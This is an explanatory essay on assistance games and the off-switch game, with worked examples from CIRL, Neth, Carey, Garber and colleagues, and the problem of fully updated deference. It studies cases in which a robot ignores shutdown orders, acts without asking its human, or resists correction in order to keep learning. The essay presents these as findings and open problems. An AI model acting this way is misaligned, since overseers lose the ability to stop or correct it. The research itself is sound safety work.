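# Critiques of what assistance games assume about humans

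## Assistance games and what they assume about people

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working on the same task. Both players receive the same payoff, which is whatever the person values, but at the start only the person knows what that is. The machine has to help while it is still learning what the person values. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the model as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to act on what people actually want when they are prone to misstate it. The paper's name for the model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning or CIRL, is still used alongside the newer one. Dylan Hadfield-Menell later told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, that CIRL was the simplest base case of a wider family of games.

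Researchers still build on assistance games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used one to train a building assistant for Minecraft, and offered the approach as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Unlike RLHF, where the person supplies ratings from outside the model, an assistance game includes the person as a player, so its designer has to decide what that person is like. Most criticism of assistance games concerns those decisions.

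### Rewards, policies and inference

A reward function gives each situation and action a number, higher for better. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Planning starts from a reward function and works out a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. For example, if someone makes coffee every morning when there is tea in the same cupboard, that is some evidence that coffee has a higher reward for them than tea.

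Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning directly to align a machine. The first is that if a robot watches a person get coffee every morning and adopts the reward it infers, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the person's reward from the beginning, so that it learns from the morning routine and has the person's coffee ready the next day.

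The other, deeper flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as acting as if no robot were there. A person who knows that a robot is learning might explain the steps, point out where the spare coffee is, and let the robot brew a few bad pots. These are inefficient ways to get coffee, so an algorithm that interprets every action as an efficient attempt to get coffee cannot account for them. The proposed solution is to make the person a player in the game, with a reason to teach the robot.

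### The 2016 definition

A CIRL game has these parts:

- S, a set of possible states of the world.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T, a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ, a set of possible reward parameters. The true one, θ, is static, and only the human observes it.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward function. It yields one number at each step, and both players receive it.
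- P₀, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ. Both players know it, so it serves as their common prior.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards.

Play begins with a random draw from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and observe each other's actions. The transition rule then produces the next state. The best policy pair maximises the expected discounted total reward, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)].

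The reward parameter can encode almost anything. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that in a coding task it could be the set of tests the finished program should pass. In their Minecraft game, it is the house the player has in mind, one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities.

The human teaches and the robot learns because they share a common payoff, which is higher when the robot knows more about θ. The definition of the game does not itself require either behavior.

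The definition also makes the problem much easier to compute. Cooperative games in which each player holds private information are known to be hard in general, and the standard algorithms take doubly exponential time. In a CIRL game, the only private information is θ, which the human learns in full before the first move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to prove that every CIRL game reduces to a decision problem for a single actor who cannot see part of the state, with only |S| × |Θ| hidden states. The robot can therefore act optimally using just the current state and its current probabilities over θ, without remembering the history of play. The reduced problem can still be very hard to solve. The proof as written requires θ to be static and known to the human from the start.

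### Paperclips and staples

The same paper gives a small two-move example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. θ lies between 0 and 1, and the robot begins by treating every value as equally likely. The human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

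Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one staple and one paperclip when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. The robot knows this rule and sees the human make two staples. It concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. In the final phase, the robot acts alone and learns nothing more, so it does best by acting as if θ were 1/6. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples.

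The remaining question is which rule the human should follow. Suppose θ = 0.49, so staples are slightly better. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then make ninety more, worth 45.9 at the true θ. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes fifty of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the human's turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

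In the best policy pair, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 to 0.554. At the lower limit, 92 staples are worth as much as 51 of each. A human who considered just their own output would make one of each only at θ = 0.5.

So the action "one of each" indicates that θ = 0.5 if the human is ignoring the robot, that θ is between 1/3 and 2/3 under the simple rule, and that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 under the best pair. The robot cannot interpret the human's actions without some assumption about the policy that produced them.

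Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that computing the best pair of policies is "not the same as 'solving' a CIRL game". The best pair shows how well the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ. But nobody can program the human to follow an agreed policy, and the paper left for future work how two independent actors arrive at policies that suit each other. Ten years later, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) still treats coordination as one of two central challenges, even though the players have no conflict of interest. The other is the large number of policy pairs.

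### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the 2016 paper, put the idea in general terms in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He offers three principles, meant as guidance for the people who design AI systems and not as rules to code into them:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
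3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Both "preferences" and "behaviour" are very broad here. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) takes preferences to range over complete futures and gambles between them. Behaviour covers choices, commands and requests, as well as inaction, the things people have made and the social structures they live in.

An assistance game expresses each principle mathematically. The common payoff is the machine's objective, the prior over θ represents its uncertainty, and the human's observed actions are its evidence. The case for safety depends largely on the uncertainty. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argues that this uncertainty can give a robot a reason to leave its off switch working.

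### Noisy rationality

The third principle requires a way to infer preferences from behaviour that allows for people's mistakes. Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses. The player made a bad move at some point, and a machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational might well conclude that the player wanted to lose.

The usual bridge is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to bring many kinds of human feedback under one formula. In its simplest form, the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c from a set C is:

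P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summing over every option c′ in C

The number β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose any option, whatever its value. As β grows, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1.

In the office supplies example, let θ = 0.25, so that two staples are worth 1.5, one of each is worth 1 and two paperclips are worth 0.5. With β = 2, the human makes two staples about 67% of the time, one of each 24% and two paperclips 9%, because each half-unit of lost reward cuts the odds by a factor of about 2.7. With β = 10, the human makes two staples more than 99% of the time. The human still makes mistakes under this model, but the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the reward it loses.

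The robot then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies its prior probability for each reward function by the probability of the observed choice under that function, then rescales the results so they sum to one. A consistent pattern of choices shifts these probabilities much more than a single odd choice does.

Jeon and colleagues also justify this formula as the distribution that adds the least further information when all we know about a person is that their choices come, on average, within some fixed margin of the best available. A wider margin means a lower β. The model is also used well beyond assistance games. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model of human decision-making and notes that reward learning usually treats β as one fixed number for all of a person's feedback.

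A robot can do worse when it expects people to be more rational. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot expected a teaching human to be, and measured how much reward it later lost through not knowing θ. The loss was smallest at intermediate settings. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what it sees. If it expects perfect behaviour, many values of θ lead to the same path, so the human cannot show it which value is correct.

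### The assumptions

**A reward exists and is fixed.** The model reduces everything the person cares about to one number for each combination of state and actions, and θ does not change during play. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that θ can stand for what a person would want overall, somewhat like welfare in moral philosophy, or for something closer to how the person feels from day to day. The definition is compatible with either reading.

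**The human knows the reward.** The human observes θ before the first move. Their actions must respond to the real θ rather than to a guess about it, though they need not be able to write the reward down. Noisy rationality alone does not relax this assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the formula for noisy rationality describes a failure to optimise a reward, and that a person who is still learning needs a further model.

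**The human acts nearly rationally.** The formal definition allows the human any policy, but the optimal pair of policies has the human play perfectly, including when teaching the assistant. Applied work generally substitutes a weaker assumption, often noisy rationality, under which the person tends to choose better options and makes larger mistakes less often. Some model of the human is still required, and Laidlaw and colleagues name the need for an accurate one as one of the two main obstacles to using assistance games in complex settings.

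**Both players know the game and the prior.** The human and the robot agree on the possible states and actions, how actions change the world, which rewards are possible, and how likely each reward is at the start. The person's true reward is one of those possible rewards. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) explain in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that the shared prior lets either player work out what the robot believes at any moment, for any given human policy. A human who could not do this would be teaching the robot without knowing what it believed.

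**Assistance games assume that the robot cannot change θ or how the human reasons.** The robot's actions change the state of the world through the transition rule, and the notation deliberately keeps θ separate from that state. The robot can influence what the person does next only by changing the person's circumstances or the evidence they have about the robot. In the version that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, θ can differ from one round to the next, but the whole sequence is fixed before play starts, so the robot cannot affect it.

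**The robot shares the human's payoff, and the designer wants it to.** The robot's payoff is exactly the human's reward. Principal–agent theory in economics deals with employees who have desires of their own, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hold that in AI the misalignment arises entirely from the gap in information, because anyone who could characterise the correct reward function could program it in. This assumes that the designer would choose to do so. The game has only two players, the human and the robot, and leaves out the company that builds, sells or runs the robot.

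## Proofs about deferring to a person who makes mistakes

An assistance game gives a robot a reason to learn what a person wants. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Russell, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Pieter Abbeel studied whether the robot will also let that person stop it. They worried that a robot with almost any goal has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. They asked whether uncertainty about the goal could remove that reason.

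### The off-switch game

The game lasts one round. The robot has a single action in mind, which is worth some amount U to the human. The human knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- **Act** without consulting the human. Both players receive U.
- **Switch itself off.** Both receive 0.
- **Defer**, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human either allows it, and both receive U, or switches the robot off, and both receive 0.

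"Act" covers anything that takes the decision away from the human. Disabling the off switch is one way of doing that.

Suppose the human is rational, allowing the action when U is zero or more and stopping it when U is negative. If the action is good, deferring yields U, the same as acting. If it is bad, deferring yields 0, the same as switching off. Deferring therefore matches the better of the other two options for every value of U, so its expected value can't be lower than either of theirs. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both. This is the paper's first theorem, and it holds even if the robot is highly confident in its plan. In an exchange that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Russell says the robot will ask first unless it is already certain what the human will decide.

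The proof assumes that the human's decision depends on U. If only an event unrelated to U, such as a lightning strike, could stop the robot, waiting would be worth a weighted average of U and 0, and the robot would do at least as well by acting or switching itself off, whichever looked better. The proof also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives a file-deletion example in which each player has private information. Always asking a perfectly rational human yields 1 on average, while the best pair of policies, in which the robot sometimes acts without asking, yields 7/4.

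Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*. A robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. By the robot's estimate, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks, Alice has a 60% chance of saying yes, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. Asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so the robot asks.

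### What happens when Alice gets it wrong

In the same example, asking remains the better choice only if Alice's error rate is low enough. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, regardless of the stakes. When she answers correctly, asking is worth 18, as before. When she answers wrongly, she turns down the good bookings and accepts the bad ones. Bad bookings come up 40% of the time and are worth −20 on average, so asking is then worth −8. The expected value of asking is therefore 18(1 − e) − 8e, or 18 − 26e, which exceeds 10 only when e is below 8/26, or about 31%.

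That margin is generous, but it shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident. Neth considers a robot that puts the value of the booking between −10 and 90. Booking is now worth 40 and asking an infallible Alice is worth 40.5, so her veto adds at most half a point. With errors, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, which falls below 40 once e passes about 1.2%.

Both figures come from the same formula, which applies when acting looks better than doing nothing: the losses the robot expects from bad cases, divided by the sum of those losses and the gains it expects from good ones. This gives 8/(8 + 18) in the first case and 0.5/(0.5 + 40.5) in the second. So for any error rate above zero, some robot is confident enough to act without asking. *The Off-Switch Game* proves that in the limiting case, where the robot is certain what U is, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational,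 and even then it only ties with the robot's best alternative.

### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

A flat error rate may be too harsh on Alice, since people are presumably more careful when more depends on the answer. The off-switch paper uses the noisy rationality model, under which the probability that the human allows the action is:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The scale of β here is the reverse of the one in the earlier formula for noisy rationality. The human is perfectly rational at β = 0, and their choice approaches a coin toss as β grows.

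The paper's second theorem gives the robot's incentive to defer, Δ, which is the value of deferring minus the value of its best alternative. It assumes that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[dπ/dU] − |μ| Pr(correction)

The robot should defer when Δ is positive. The terms are as follows:

- σ² measures how uncertain the robot is about the value of its action.
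- E[dπ/dU] is the average increase in the human's chance of saying yes when the action becomes slightly more valuable. It is a loose measure of rationality. If the human's answer has nothing to do with U, it is zero.
- |μ| is how far the robot's best guess lies from zero, and so how much it expects to lose if someone overrules a correct guess.
- Pr(correction) is the probability that the human does overrule that guess, by stopping an action that looked good or allowing one that looked bad.

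The first product is what the robot expects to gain from the human correcting it at the right times. By a standard identity for normal distributions, this gain equals the covariance between the action's value, U, and the human's probability of allowing the action. The second product is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random. The gain is zero if the robot is certain of U, because σ² is then zero, or if the human's answers are unrelated to U. In either case, a robot with a clear favorite among its options has no reason to ask the human.

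The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has little idea whether the car is doing it. As an illustration, let μ = 10, σ = 2 and β = 20. The toddler would then stop the car about 38% of the time. The first term is about 0.05 and the second about 3.8, so deferring loses roughly 3.7 of the 10 points the trip is worth.

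How many mistakes a robot can tolerate depends heavily on the error model. If Alice's mistakes follow the noisy rationality formula, the confident hotel robot does better by asking than by booking until β reaches about 6.6, when she answers wrongly about 8% of the time. With a flat error rate, the limit was 1.2%. The robot can tolerate more mistakes under noisy rationality because most of them concern bookings that are worth close to nothing either way. A designer therefore needs to know whether people err when it matters, as well as how often they err. Noisy rationality assumes that people err less when more is at stake, which favors asking.

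Making the robot more uncertain, with a larger σ², increases its incentive to defer but can also make it less helpful. The paper considers a designer who builds a robot for unknown customers and can set how uncertain it will be. The average value to customers is highest when the robot is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants. Uncertainty beyond that level reduces the value, and the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

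### Other models of the person

Normal beliefs and softmax errors (the exponential pattern above) make the algebra easy, but they are strong assumptions. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, do without both. They allow the robot any belief about U and the human any pattern of mistakes, and they prove that five numbers settle what the robot should do:

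- the probability that the action is good;
- the average value of the action when it is good;
- the average value when it is bad;
- the probability that the human decides correctly when it is good;
- the probability that the human decides correctly when it is bad.

The value of deferring is the expected gain from good actions that the human correctly allows, minus the expected loss from bad actions that the human wrongly allows. With the hotel numbers and the same error rate for good and bad actions, this gives the 31% threshold again.

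Separating the two kinds of mistake also shows that almost all of the confident robot's reason for bypassing Alice comes from the chance that she will stop it by mistake. If she never refused a good booking but approved every bad one, asking would be worth 40, the same as not asking. If she never approved a bad booking but refused more than about 1.2% of the good ones, asking would be worse than booking without asking. It seems unfortunate that the incentive comes from this kind of mistake, because the purpose of the off switch is to let people stop a robot that is confident and wrong.

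Wängberg and colleagues represent a fallible human as a rational player with a random utility function. With some probability this player wants what the real human wants, and otherwise it wants the exact opposite. They treat the game as one with potential conflict because a robot that distrusts Alice's judgment can disagree with her about what is good for her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that people who make mistakes are not trying to minimize their own utility. This is a fair complaint about realism, but it doesn't affect the theorem, because when there are only two options, every mistake is a choice of the worse one, whatever caused it. Their stronger objection is that the robot in the 2017 model never learns anything about the human's preferences before it decides.

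Benavoli and colleagues add that step by having the human first send a message, a list of choices between pairs of options. For instance, Alice might say which recipe she prefers in each of several pairs of risotto recipes. The robot uses this list to estimate her utility function and then proposes a new recipe. It can go ahead with the new recipe, stay with her current one, or let her decide. Alice is boundedly rational, in that random noise affects both her list and her final decision, so she tends to get close calls wrong.

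They prove four results, one for each combination of a rational or boundedly rational human and a certain or uncertain robot:

| | Robot is certain of the human's utility | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human is rational | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human is boundedly rational | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal in some cases |

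Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference to a fallible person, but it isn't sufficient. Much the same holds when the human's limitation is an inability to tell similar options apart, and when the human has several competing utilities that don't reduce to one number. (If asking has a cost, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a rational human.)

They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly generated utility function and 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. They treat this robot as equivalent to one that uses an ordinary neural network, and conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty. Three other robots, which tracked their uncertainty with varying degrees of approximation, behaved similarly to one another. Because the simulated people followed the noise model that the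 robots assumed, the simulations test the mathematics and the approximations, not how robots would treat real people. The model also assumes that both players know the robot's prior, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

### Is deferring the same as learning?

The off-switch paper compares its first theorem to a classic result about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose you have to choose among some actions and can first observe some evidence E for free. Good showed that:

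Σ p(E) · max E[utility | E] ≥ max E[utility]

The left side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best action given what you find, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Looking can't lower the expected value, because you can still take the action you would have chosen without looking. If asking Alice is a way of looking, the robot should always be willing to ask.

The first of Neth's two arguments against this is that the robot may not value information, because Good's theorem only covers agents that maximize expected utility and are certain they will update by Bayes' rule. Some alternative decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and agents that follow them can rationally refuse free evidence because evidence sometimes misleads. Agents that are averse to ambiguity, which dislike gambles whose probabilities they can't determine, can refuse it too.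 Designers could avoid building such agents, but Neth points out that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and might want their assistants to be the same.

Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so real systems will at best approximate it. An advanced system would presumably also recognize that it might update incorrectly. Neth argues that if an agent has any nonzero probability of updating incorrectly, there is some situation in which it should turn down free information.

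This argument is weaker than it first appears, at least against the original theorem. If Alice is infallible and her answer takes effect automatically, deferring gives the better of the two outcomes at every possible value of U. A risk-averse robot then has no reason to avoid deferring, and it doesn't need to update on anything. The argument applies if the robot hears Alice's answer and then makes its own decision. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that the argument depends on the version of the game.

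In the second argument, all of Good's assumptions hold, but Alice's answer might be misleading. The robot could mishear her, or she could be lying, perhaps for strategic reasons, or deceiving herself about what she wants. The arithmetic is the same as for mistakes, so a confident robot does better by booking without asking if the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%.

Neth explains why this is consistent with Good's theorem. Deferring gives the robot information but also takes away its choice, since it has to do what Alice says. Suppose 2% of answers are misleading. Deferring is worth about 39.7. Listening to Alice while staying free to ignore her is worth 40, the same as booking straight away, because the robot will book no matter what she says. Even after a "no", it calculates that the booking is worth about 2.8 on average. So the robot never has a reason to avoid hearing from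 Alice, but that isn't very reassuring if it has no reason to obey her.

I think this is the more damaging of the two arguments, because it requires nothing unusual about the robot.

### Should the robot override people who err often?

A natural reply is that none of this is a problem. If Alice is unreliable and the robot has good grounds for confidence, it should go ahead, because deferring would serve her worse. The toddler in the car is a convincing case. On Filan's podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell gave a similar example with an adult. A self-driving car shouldn't wait for instructions from a passenger who hasn't been paying attention, because someone who has to remember how to drive at short notice will probably do worse than the car's best guess.

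Neth accepts that the robot is acting rationally given its beliefs. This is reassuring only if the robot started with a sensible prior. Suppose the booking is really worth between −40 and 60, the robot believes it is worth between −10 and 90, and Alice is wrong 5% of the time. The robot values asking at 38.45 and booking at 40, so it books. By the true figures, asking was worth 16.7 and booking only 10. Making the robot uncertain about the reward was attractive because nobody knows how to write down the correct reward function. Writing down the correct prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard, and once Alice can err, whether the robot lets her stop it depends on that prior.

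The reply also assumes that the robot can tell when a person is making a mistake. Filan asked Hadfield-Menell whether a robot could distinguish a human who is being irrational from one who knows something the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell answered that in at least some cases it could not. He thinks a robot should weigh whether to obey only when its designers have done a good job of identifying what matters to the decision. Otherwise it should defer, at least for a long initial period.

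Some apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who regards two options as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't tied. If she has to pick one, she may pick differently on different days. They prove that she will look boundedly rational to a robot that assumes she can rank everything. By the results above, such a robot has less reason to defer to her, even though she has made no error. They propose letting people say that they can't compare the options, which the usual methods of collecting preference data don't allow.

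Neth's arguments refute the guarantee that robots will defer, but they don't show that robots would resist often. With Russell's original numbers, Alice could be wrong more than a quarter of the time and the robot would still ask her. Neth replies that a single failure could be irreversible, as with Russell's hypothetical robot that fixes the climate by a method that permanently turns the sky orange. Neth also argues that misleading signals are common in ordinary life, so nobody has good grounds for assuming that failures would be rare.

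According to Neth, a proof of safety therefore needs strong assumptions about the robot and the person to reach a strong conclusion, but those assumptions may not hold for any real system. Weaker assumptions apply more widely but prove very little. Neth leaves open the possibility that someone will find assumptions in between that apply to real systems and still prove something substantial.

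## Proofs about a robot that misunderstands the game

Even if Alice never makes a mistake, the theorem that a robot gains by deferring to her holds only if the robot has the right model of the game. The robot has to know which rewards are possible, how likely each one is, what Alice can see and how long play will last. Most of the results below keep the human rational, or very nearly so, and make the robot wrong about one of these things.

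### A sign error in the reward

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers programmers who make a mistake in the reward function itself. A system is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Carey's examples show how easily a coding error can make a system incorrigible.

In the main example, the reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or start a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. If the robot starts the risky action, the human can still order it to shut down before any harm is done. Shutting down is worth 0.

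There is a 90% chance that the programmers entered the formula correctly. Otherwise they got a sign wrong, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. The robot has the right prior over θ but doesn't account for the possibility that its formula is wrong. It expects the human to give the best order more than 99% of the time.

Suppose that θ = 1 and the robot has the faulty formula:

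1. The human orders the safe action. By the robot's formula, the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it beats the safe one whatever θ is. The robot treats the order as a slip and starts the risky action.
2. The human orders a shutdown. The robot compares 0 with 2 or 54, decides that this must be a slip too, and carries on.
3. The human loses 50.

The robot is still uncertain about θ, but none of the values it considers possible would make the risky action a bad idea, so no order can convince the robot not to take it.

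This happens 5% of the time and lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.45, so even with the best possible orders the game is worth −1.05, and the human would do better without the robot. With these payoffs, the robot is worse than nothing once the chance of a faulty formula exceeds about 6%. Carey chose the numbers to illustrate that such a failure is possible, so they don't measure how likely it is.

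A wrong prior can cause the same problem. A robot that had the correct formula but assigned zero probability to θ = 1 would value the risky action at 2 and ignore the same orders.

One repair is to hard-code obedience to shutdown orders. The human can then order the safe action every time, and order a shutdown if the robot starts the risky one. This yields 1 when the formula is right and 0 when it is wrong, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which the human can't stop it, it takes that route. A large reward for shutting down doesn't work either, because a robot with the correct formula then also shuts down and does nothing useful.

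A subtler method, utility indifference, gives the robot extra reward equal to what it would otherwise expect to lose by shutting down. In Carey's version, this works if avoiding the off switch slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails if doing so slightly raises it, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

The robot could also test its own model by obeying for a trial period and deferring permanently if it predicts the human's orders badly. Carey's counterexample is a robot that mistakes a good action and a bad one for a single action, and always performs the bad version. The human orders the good action every time, so the robot's predictions look perfect. After the trial, it stops deferring and performs the bad action repeatedly. If the good action was shutting down, the robot ignores shutdown orders from then on.

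People want an off switch mainly for cases in which something else has already gone wrong, so implementation errors are a fair objection to assistance games even though they can make any method fail. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the prior and the reward function are wrong. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks a design like this could fit within the CIRL framework.

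### More than one round

The original off-switch game ends after one decision, and asking the human carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with relaxing both assumptions. In Freedman and Gleave's example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. Action a is worth −1 each time the robot performs it, and action b is worth 1.

In the first round, the robot proposes a. The human can answer only "go ahead" or "shut down", so the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that a is a bad idea, but nothing about b. If it obeys, the total payoff is 0. If it ignores the order, sits out the round and proposes b in the next one, the human agrees and they earn 1 in each of the remaining 99 rounds. The robot's best policy is therefore to disobey, even though the human is perfectly rational.

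Adding a third answer, "wait", which tells the robot not to do a but to stay on, fixes this. A rational human would say "wait" as long as the robot still had something useful to offer, so an order to shut down would imply that it doesn't, and the robot would have no reason to stay on. This only works if the human knows that b is available.

Longer games also make it harder for the human to be rational, because a plan that covers many rounds is difficult to judge. If the robot knows that the human wrongly rejects good plans 10% of the time, it may do better by overruling some rejections. Splitting the plan into small steps makes each one easier to judge but requires many more questions, and a robot that shares the human's payoff has to account for the time and trouble of answering them. In the hotel example, asking Alice raised the expected value from 10 to 18, so the robot should ask only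 if her time and trouble reduce the payoff by less than 8, or by less than half a point for the more confident robot.

These failures are much milder than Carey's. The robot in the 100-round game refuses to shut down, but it pauses and asks about something else instead of taking action a.

### A robot that knows something the human doesn't

In the file-deletion game from Garber and colleagues, private information is what makes it best for the robot to sometimes act without asking a perfectly rational human. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The robot knows whether the code it has for deleting the files is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

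| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. Not running the code is worth 0, so the average payoff is 1.

Now suppose the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human can infer that any question is about modern code, and so refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The robot takes the decision away from the human half the time, partly so that the human can learn from a question which kind of code the robot has.

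It might seem that a robot would ask more often if the human knew more, but the opposite can happen. In a second example there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the robot does best by always asking. The human refuses on version 1 and agrees on version 2, and the average payoff is 1. If the human sees the full number, agreeing on version 1.1 becomes worthwhile because of the payoff from type B. Always asking then yields an average of 7/6. But the robot can do better by running type A without asking, which loses 2 on version 1.1, as always asking does, but gains an extra 1 on version 1.0. The average rises to 4/3, and the robot asks only about type B.

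Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything the robot knows, and never deferring is optimal if the robot knows everything the human knows. The first case arises when the robot can tell the human everything it knows, and the second when the human can tell the robot everything. With limited communication, however, letting the robot send more messages can make it defer less.

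Most of this still holds if the human infers nothing from being asked. Extra information can lower the payoff for such a human, so a robot that controls what the human sees may gain by showing less.

None of these robots is making a mistake, and by the shared payoff the human is better off when they act alone. Garber and colleagues give two reasons to care anyway. It is useful to know when a robot has an incentive to avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good, and a payoff function may leave out some of what people want. Another problem is that someone who sees a robot run code without asking can't easily tell whether it has useful private information or one of Carey's sign errors. Garber and colleagues leave open how often cases like theirs arise in practice.

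### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty, which should shrink as it learns. The problem of fully updated deference is that a robot expecting to learn more may have no reason to accept being shut down, even before it has learned anything. Astral Codex Ten presents this problem as the response of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, to the assistance games agenda of Russell's group at Berkeley.

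The standard account, Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, starts with a robot that thinks three utility functions are equally likely to be the correct one. No outcome is close to the best for all three, and the robot believes that humans know which one is right. It starts to act on the first, sees its programmers heading for the off switch and concludes that the first is wrong, which leaves the second and third at 50% each.

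Suppose, for example, that the best compromise between these two is worth 40 under either of them, and that if the robot shuts down, humans will pursue the correct one and achieve 60. The robot could achieve 100 by pursuing the correct one itself, but it doesn't know which that is. It should therefore shut down, which is what its uncertainty is meant to make it do.

But the robot can also avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which utility function is correct, and then pursue that one. This is worth nearly 100, more than the 60. The robot only has to foresee that it will be able to learn which function is correct, so it has an incentive to resist shutdown from the start.

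Making it impossible for the robot to learn which utility function is correct doesn't help. The robot had a reason to defer to humans only because their behavior depends on which function is correct, and that dependence also lets the robot learn by watching them. If it could learn nothing from their behavior, it would have no reason to defer. A robot that is permanently uncertain between two utility functions maximizes their average, just as it would if that average were its programmed goal.

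This is harmless if the robot ends up with the right utility function. The worry on Arbital is that any prior people currently know how to write down would probably lead, once the robot has all the evidence, to a utility function far from what they value. The robot would then resist correction as firmly as one with a fixed, wrong goal, and would also resist attempts to change its prior. Astral Codex Ten's comic example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color and is unsure only which color that is.

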